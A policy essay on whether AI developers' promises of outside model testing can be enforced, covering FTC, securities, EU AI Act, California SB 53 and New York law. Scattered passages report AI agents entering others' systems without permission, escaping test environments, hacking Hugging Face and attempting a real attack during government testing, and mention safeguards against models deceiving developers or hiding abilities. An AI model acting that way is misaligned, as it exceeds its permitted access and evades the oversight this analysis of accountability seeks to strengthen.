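The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most American websites' privacy policies began as voluntary promises. Since the late 1990s the FTC has treated these policies as statements to customers and has taken action against companies that did not follow them.

The FTC's closest precedent for AI pledges involves the US–EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for companies that handled Europeans' personal data. Members certified every year that they followed its privacy principles. In January 2014 the FTC settled with 12 companies that still claimed to be members after their certifications had lapsed. It did not have to show that they had mishandled data, because the claim to be a member was itself false. An AI company that claimed to take part in CAISI's testing after dropping out would be in a similar position.

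Later in 2014 the FTC acted against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe had said it rechecked every website each year, but it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times. It paid $200,000. The same reasoning could apply to an AI auditor that claimed to have tested models it had never examined.

In another case, Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, began renting out customers' details in 2003 after promising not to. It then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In the 2004 settlement, it gave up the $4,608 it had earned. A company can usually change a promise for the future, but it cannot use the new wording to excuse what it did under the old one.

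These sums are small because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped the agency from using its preferred court procedure to win refunds for customers. The agency normally gets an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to mislead customers in the same way again. It can then seek a fine of up to about $53,000 (in 2025) for each violation of the order, so the total can be very large when one statement misleads millions of people.

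In 2011, after a privacy dispute over its social network Buzz, Google accepted an FTC order that required independent privacy assessments every two years for two decades. The next year it paid $22.5 million for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser with advertising cookies after telling them it would not. The FTC also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising association's voluntary code. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a separate FTC order. If an AI company misled customers about outside testing, a similar order could turn its pledge into a binding duty to undergo independent assessments.

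### Would customers care?

Materiality would probably be the hardest part of a case about access to models. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims about its product are material, but the company can produce evidence that they are not. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals has probably never heard of AISI and would not cancel a subscription because AISI had two days with the latest model instead of 20.

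Business customers would make a better case. A hospital might buy only models that outsiders have tested, and the FTC could use the hospital's purchasing rules as evidence. It could also use sales presentations that mention government testing, or a company's own research on why customers trust it. A company that spent money advertising its outside tests would have trouble arguing that they didn't matter to customers.

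It also matters where the company made the promise. A statement that ministers publish after a summit is not obviously marketing, and the US Constitution gives political speech much more protection than advertising. Nike argued that its statements had this stronger protection when Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued it over letters and press releases in which it denied mistreating workers at its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's highest court ruled four to three that such statements could count as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but declined to decide it, and Nike settled in 2003 by giving $1.5 million to a labour standards group.

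Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but states have similar laws that their attorneys general can enforce, and many also let customers sue. California voters tightened their state's law in 2004, so a private person must now have lost money or property to sue. Washington, DC, allows some non-profits to sue on behalf of consumers. In 2024 its highest local court revived a case in which the environmental group Earth Island Institute accused Coca-Cola of misleading people about its sustainability. Coca-Cola argued that its recycling goals were only aspirations, but the court held that even aspirational statements can mislead. A group that monitors AI companies could try the same approach without finding an injured customer.

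Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a voluntary code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the company has told them it follows the code. The commitment has to be "firm" and "capable of being verified", and the breach has to be likely to affect a consumer's decision. A promise of 20 business days of access to each new model could meet these conditions, but a promise of access "as appropriate" would not be firm enough.

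### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke consumer protection law. It sent each company a subpoena of more than 50 pages on 14 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but would not say more. The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

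Most of what is known about the inquiry's scope comes from an anonymous source who spoke to Axios. The FTC wants documents about recent incidents in which the companies' AI agents entered other organisations' systems without permission, and about the safeguards meant to prevent this. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials and privacy documents, and planned to send demands to other companies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

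The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. That comparison could include claims about outside testing, although promises of access to models are not among the reported subjects. The agency can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before accusing anyone, so it could obtain access dates and correspondence with testers that the public never sees.

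Whether the FTC would use that power against a company that withholds a model depends partly on politics. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget. He might be reluctant to punish a company for keeping a model from AISI if the White House had asked the company to do so. State attorneys general are more independent of the president, and eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October.

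### Broken pledges and investors

Investors can sue over statements that would not matter to ordinary customers. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, they have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They also have to show that they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares, and that they lost money because of it.

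Companies often defend themselves by arguing that a statement was puffery, meaning praise too vague for any sensible investor to rely on. This defense worked for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the company's code of ethics and resigned in 2010 after an inquiry into his expenses and his relationship with a contractor. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that a code of ethics is "inherently aspirational" and is not a claim that everyone is obeying it.

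The defence failed for Massey Energy, a coal company that had made safety a central part of what it told investors. It had said it put safety first and had supported this with low accident rates, which investors could compare with its records. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, and investors sued. A judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and the company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million.

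The case against the Brazilian mining company Vale is a closer parallel to outside testing of AI. One of Vale's dams collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, accused Vale of manipulating dam safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates while it assured investors that its dams were safe. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. An AI company could face a similar accusation if it told investors that its models had passed outside tests but had given the testers a different model.

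All three cases followed a scandal or a disaster. Investors are unlikely to sue over a missed test that never affects the share price, because they would have no loss to recover. Securities law is therefore a poor way to catch a company that skips a test when no visible harm follows.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The sale makes it subject to a stricter rule, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Buyers of these shares can sue over a false or misleading statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. They do not have to show that the company knew the statement was false or, usually, that they relied on it.

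In 1995, Congress gave legal protection to many forecasts and plans, provided that companies attach meaningful warnings to them. This safe harbour would cover some promises about future testing, but not statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore could not use it to defend its prospectus, though it can use it for many later statements. Specific warnings in a prospectus still help, because judges developed a similar defence that does apply to initial offerings.

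Anthropic warned investors about risks across 93 pages of its IPO filing, by the count in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, including that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. It also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a warning that there is "no assurance" the company's efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed.

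The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". If an investor sued over a model withheld from AISI and relied on this phrase, a court would probably treat it as puffery. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a more specific statement on outside testing. By his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will take other steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. If he is right, investors could check whether any evaluators arrive, but to win a case they would have to show that the company misdescribed its plans when it filed, not just that it later changed them.

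Warnings do not protect a company that describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. An appeals court let investors sue over this in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place in 2024. This could matter for an amendment that Anthropic filed on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. If Anthropic had already met the threshold, "may" would have been misleading, but nothing public suggests that it had.

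Investors would also struggle to complain about facts they could have read in the newspapers, such as Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. But a serious dispute with the American government over testing could well be material if the company had kept it secret. The June export restrictions showed how directly the government's attitude can affect sales. Anthropic itself warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

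The possible damages are large, but they depend on the share price. Suppose the prospectus had falsely claimed that CAISI tested every model, and the price fell to $75, $8 below the offering price, when the truth came out. Someone who had bought 1,000 shares in the offering and still held them could claim up to $8,000 under section 11. For all 980 million shares, the maximum would be $7.84 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. But the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. If the news had cut the price from there to $85, buyers in the offering would have had no section 11 claim, because their shares would still have been worth more than the $83 they paid. People who had paid $97 could have sued only under Rule 10b-5, and would have had to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

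Anthropic's shareholders have little power to replace its management, so lawsuits matter more to them than to most shareholders. A company controlled by the seven founders has 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a separate trust generally chooses most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. For Anthropic, that is about 24,000 shares at the offer price. But directors have wide discretion over this balance, so a decision to skip one test would probably not be enough to win such a case.

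### Who can sue, and for what

| Legal route | Who can bring a case | What evidence they can compel | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony, before suing | An order; usually fines only for violating it later |
| State consumer laws | Attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Attorneys general can usually demand evidence before suing, customers only afterwards | Orders, refunds and fines, such as up to $2,500 per violation in California |
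| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers of shares covered by the registration statement | Usually nothing until a judge has refused to dismiss the case | The fall in value below the price paid, counting no more than the offer price |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors who bought or sold, and the SEC | The SEC can issue subpoenas before suing; investors usually have to wait for a judge to refuse dismissal | Investors' losses; fines and repayment of profits to the SEC |

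Investors who sue have to describe the false statement in detail before they can see any of the company's documents, which is a serious obstacle when the evidence is secret. A case about an access promise would therefore probably begin with a leak, a tester's report or a government investigation.

A private company faces the same consumer laws as a listed one, and Rule 10b-5 also applies when it sells shares privately. The SEC used this rule against the blood-testing company Theranos, which had raised more than $700 million without listing its shares. A jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. But section 11 does not cover private sales, and a private company publishes no prospectus or quarterly reports for outsiders to compare with its conduct. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so it is less exposed to legal action than Anthropic.

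Some AI developers are small parts of much larger listed companies. Google's investors, for example, would have difficulty showing that one late test of Gemini mattered to the value of the whole business. Investors in Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would face a different problem over his promise to release Grok 3. Musk made the promise in August 2025, when xAI was private, and the deadline had passed by the time SpaceX sold shares to the public, which the Los Angeles Times reports happened in June 2026.

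### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If companies can be sued or fined for breaking promises, they may stop making them. The rules on puffery make this worse, because a company that promises "responsible" testing is safer from lawsuits than one that promises a specific period, such as 20 business days. The State of AI, a website, made a similar argument about Anthropic's prospectus before the company filed it. It argued that frank warnings about AI, which had not carried this risk before, would give hostile lawyers and senators material to use against the company.

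Environmental pledges provide some evidence for this. In June 2024 Canada passed a law against unsupported environmental claims, and the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, promptly removed the content from its website, blaming uncertainty about the law. About three months after the court in Washington revived the case against Coca-Cola, the company weakened its packaging goal from 50% recycled material by 2030 to between 35% and 40% by 2035. Coca-Cola did not attribute the change to the lawsuit, and may have made it simply because it was going to miss the earlier target.

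AI companies have also reworded or withdrawn commitments, but fear of lawsuits does not seem to have been the main reason. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. When it released its first model under the third level in May 2025, its policy no longer contained that promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning tests promised in 2023. Anthropic's main list of past policy versions did not mention the change, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

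Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. It replaced this with non-binding goals and a promise of regular risk reports, some with outside review. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic was still private then, although it may already have been considering a public offering. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year.

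The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. The signatories included the contract theorist Oliver Hart, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The accusation resembles a claim of deception, but the company withdrew its pause commitment publicly and the change was widely reported, so it would be hard to show that anyone was misled.

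That difficulty is also the best answer to the worry about liability. These laws punish companies for misleading people, so a company can avoid most of the risk by announcing a change before it acts on it. If Anthropic had promised to share every new model with AISI, it could have said publicly in August 2026 that Mythos 5.1 would be an exception. AISI would still have lost its chance to test the model, but the public would have known before the launch.

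If companies faced more lawsuits, some would stop making promises they sincerely meant to keep, for fear of an honest mistake. Promises that companies never meant to keep would also disappear, but those would be no loss. Regulators could protect sincere promises by going easy on companies that quickly correct a false statement and saving penalties for those that leave it up after they know it is wrong. Companies could still respond by saying nothing, which deception law does little to prevent. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over pure silence, only over statements that the silence makes misleading. A few states have made silence less attractive by passing laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and forbid false statements about them.

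## Laws that require access or disclosure

A developer that has promised nothing may still be legally required to let outsiders test its model, or to disclose whether outsiders have tested it. The European Union can compel a developer to hand over a model. California requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved in testing each new model, and also penalises false statements about their safety commitments. New York has passed a similar act.

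| What the law does | Provision | Key words | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compels access | EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission "may request access to the general-purpose AI model concerned" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Compels disclosure | California's SB 53, section 22757.12(c) | "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | $1 million per violation |
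| Penalises false statements | California's SB 53, section 22757.12(e) | A "materially false or misleading statement" about following the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |

### The EU's power to demand a model

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Companies had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the office could only engage with them informally until 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

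The European Commission will normally start by requesting documents. *Article 91* lets it demand a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. The Commission can demand access for the evaluation through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. *Article 101* sets the fines for a company that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information.

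The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines in more detail what the Commission can ask for. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can cover the weights, the servers that host the model and the ability to change the model's internal state during a test, and can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers did.

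These powers go well beyond the access companies have given voluntarily. The regulation also covers most of the details that access promises leave out. In each demand, the Commission must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, which would prevent a company from complying by supplying a model that responds too slowly to be useful. But the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results, and it binds the experts to confidentiality.

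Article 92 also does not guarantee that anyone will test a given model. The Commission "may" ask for access, so a company can launch a model without supplying it to the AI Office unless the office demands it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the office should at least know that the model exists.

It is less clear whether the Commission could demand a model before release. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment. A company could use the same exemption to argue that the AI Office has to wait until the model is released. The Commission might reply that its regulation lets it take urgent interim measures,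 including keeping a model off the market. But it can take them only if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the act.

### What the Commission has asked for so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

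Mondaq reports that the requests to the 30 companies concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data. The Commission sent a separate set of requests, on security and independent outside evaluation, to developers it has not named. According to Nemko Digital, it asked them what access they offered to outside evaluators and how they followed up the evaluators' safety recommendations. Outsiders have rarely been able to get reliable answers to these questions, but a company that gives the Commission a false answer risks a fine.

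Mätzler notes that the requests were headed "Simple request for information". Under the act's rules for some AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request. Article 101 contains no such exception for model developers, so they would be unwise to ignore a request because of its heading.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November that the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Even a regulator with strong legal powers can therefore depend on journalists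 to learn of incidents it should investigate.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information, so it does not appear to have used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models.

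### The Code of Practice on outside evaluators

Virkkunen also told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 of the act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and conduct adversarial testing, but it does not say that outsiders must do this work. The requirement for outside testers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the act.

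Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each model with systemic risk. A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed the code's assessment. It can also go without them if it searched early and found no one qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator.

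Signatories agree that, after releasing a model, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and any visible reasoning. The code also includes a protection similar to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

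The code's weakness is that companies still choose the evaluators and can dispute the meaning of words such as "adequate". A company could comply without giving a model to AISI or any other government body. The code is still much stronger than the White House or Seoul pledges, because a regulator can demand the records. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and companies that do not sign must show in some other way that their testing meets the act's requirements.

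Signing the code is voluntary but has legal consequences. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine. The act also lets a company under scrutiny offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. For example, a company could settle a dispute with an enforceable promise to give outside evaluators 20 business days with its next model.

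### Data for researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Researchers studying risks to society can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. The regulator, not the company, decides who qualifies. A platform has 15 days to object that sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets, and if it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. Platforms must also give eligible researchers access to publicly available data without undue delay.

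On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that forbade them to collect it automatically. The others concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

The case shows that regulators can enforce a duty to give researchers access, but the fine came about two years after the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023. An AI company may launch several generations of models in that time, so such a late fine cannot replace a missed test. Article 40 covers platforms' data and does not give researchers a right to examine an unreleased model. Its rule on objections would still work well for AI testing. A developer that considered access to the weights too dangerous would have to offer an alternative,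 such as supervised access on its own premises.

### What California makes companies say

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not require any company to share a model. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law affects access promises in three ways, as shown by the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

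SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no minimum amount of outside testing, but the company must comply with its own framework. If the framework promised AISI 20 business days with every new model, giving AISI only 18 would break state law. SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary promise enforceable if the company puts it in its framework, but not if the promise appears only in a memorandum or a speech.

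A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law's text does not settle whether the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one. A company might argue that it could drop a promised test on 1 June, launch the model on 2 June and publish its explanation at the end of the month. California's attorney general could reply that the old version still applied when the model launched.

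A large developer also has to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer could comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved, or perhaps that two evaluators tested the model before release, without giving names, dates or versions. The requirement is still useful because companies now have to say whether outside evaluators were involved. Lawmakers could make it much more useful by requiring those details too.

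The duty covers only models that a company makes available to others. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months. Companies can redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

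SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a large developer is following its framework. Unlike in a consumer or securities case, the attorney general does not have to show that a customer or an investor was likely to care. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exception would probably protect a company that honestly miscounted how many days AISI had with a model, but it would not protect one that said AISI had received the model when it knew otherwise.

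Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them. According to another Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception.

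### The complaint against OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides.

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no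 definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

The dispute was about safeguards rather than access, but a vague promise of outside testing would raise the same problem. SB 53 can make a company follow its framework, but only after someone establishes what the framework means. OpenAI gave its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. That seems fair, since a promise does little to constrain a company that can decide at launch what the promise means.

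The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but that case centres on the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and does not mention SB 53.

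Bonta had obtained evidence before suing. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California's older consumer laws may also lead to larger penalties than SB 53 if a court counts each affected customer as a separate violation.

### New York, Washington and London

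New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet enforced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids false statements about them. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

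Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. Among the proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to compelling access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. Developers would have to supply the weights, code or training data on request, and those that broke the rules would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

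Anthropic had been circulating a much milder bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was not precise enough.

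Federal law could preempt, or override, the state duties. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration would need an act of Congress or a favourable court ruling. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

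SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and this exception may matter more for testing. If CAISI's agreements turn out to be binding contracts with strict confidentiality terms, a company might argue that it cannot reveal the government's part in testing a model.

In Britain, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the government could only ask for the model, because AISI had no legal power to demand it.

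### What a skipped test is worth

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is greater than what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose a company has annual revenue of $50 billion and a new model adds 2%, or $1 billion a year. Launching two weeks early is then worth about $38 million (1 billion × 2/52). This assumes that sales during those weeks add to the total instead of replacing later sales, and it ignores the cost of running the model.

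| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection and punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| A fine the size of X's | About $140 million | 27% |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 2.6% |

The company would keep $37 million of its $38 million gain even if California caught it every time. The state would have to prove 39 separate violations to make skipping the test unprofitable. The largest penalty that lawmakers removed, New York's $30 million, would also have been too small. The minimum penalty in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would total only $14 million after two weeks, but it would pass $38 million on the 39th day if the company kept selling the untested model.

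The EU's maximum fine looks much more effective, as it would deter the company even if the Commission caught it only once in 39 times. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine a tenth as large would require a 26% chance of being caught. That chance depends on the breach. The Commission knows at once if a company refuses a formal demand for a model, but if the company quietly gives its outside evaluators too little time, the Commission may find out only by asking for the records or hearing from an evaluator.

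The California penalty applies if a company breaks its own framework, while the largest EU fines are for breaking the AI Act or defying the Commission. A company that missed a test it had promised to AISI might face neither penalty.

This calculation leaves out consequences that may matter more than a fine. A lawsuit from the attorney general would bring bad publicity, lawyers' fees and demands for internal emails. An order that kept the model off the market for longer than two weeks could also cancel the gain from launching early, although an EU order would affect only European sales. Companies are also easier to deter when they have less to gain. If running the model costs half of what it earns, launching early is worth about $19 million, which is still far above California's maximum fine.

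### The case against compulsion

The most serious risk of compelled access is that someone could steal or misuse the model. A regulator that can demand staff-level access to every leading model is an obvious target for spies. Government testing can also go wrong even if no one steals the model. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a real attack during one of AISI's tests.

The EU's rules reduce this risk but do not remove it. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment. The Commission can test a model on the company's servers, so the weights can stay there. Its power to switch off logging is harder to defend on security grounds, because the logs might help a company notice a theft. Under the regulation, the Commission may use this power only as far as needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. A neutral party could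 keep the logs and open them only if something went wrong.

Compulsory testing before release would also delay models, at a cost to honest companies as well as dishonest ones. In the example above, each two-week wait costs the company $38 million, and customers get the better product two weeks later. This is a good reason to keep the testing period short and fixed, and to run it alongside the company's other preparations. A law could also let the company go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Current EU law does not require companies to wait for an official test, which avoids most of this cost, but officials may then find a dangerous fault only after the public has the model.

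Governments may also lack the staff and equipment to use the access they demand. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September 2026, after its enforcement powers had begun. The Commission's AI Office does have the support of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

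The Commission can hire more experts, but the most experienced ones often have ties to the companies. When it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research depend on agreements with developers for early access to models, so this rule could count against the people who know how to test them. The rule does not automatically exclude these evaluators. The Commission could, for example, accept an evaluator with an unpaid access agreement but reject a consultant who had earned most of her income from one company.

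Companies may also become less open with testers once the law requires them to cooperate, just as they might under a binding contract. The AI Office seems to share this concern. In published answers, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these are not enough. But legal powers may also make these conversations more productive, because a company knows what could follow if it refuses to answer. There is little evidence either way, since the Commission has had its powers for only four months and has not publicly demanded access to a model.

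Some critics suspect that large companies want regulation to hold back smaller ones. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold limits this problem, because a start-up with sales of $20 million does not have to write a framework or pay for outside tests.

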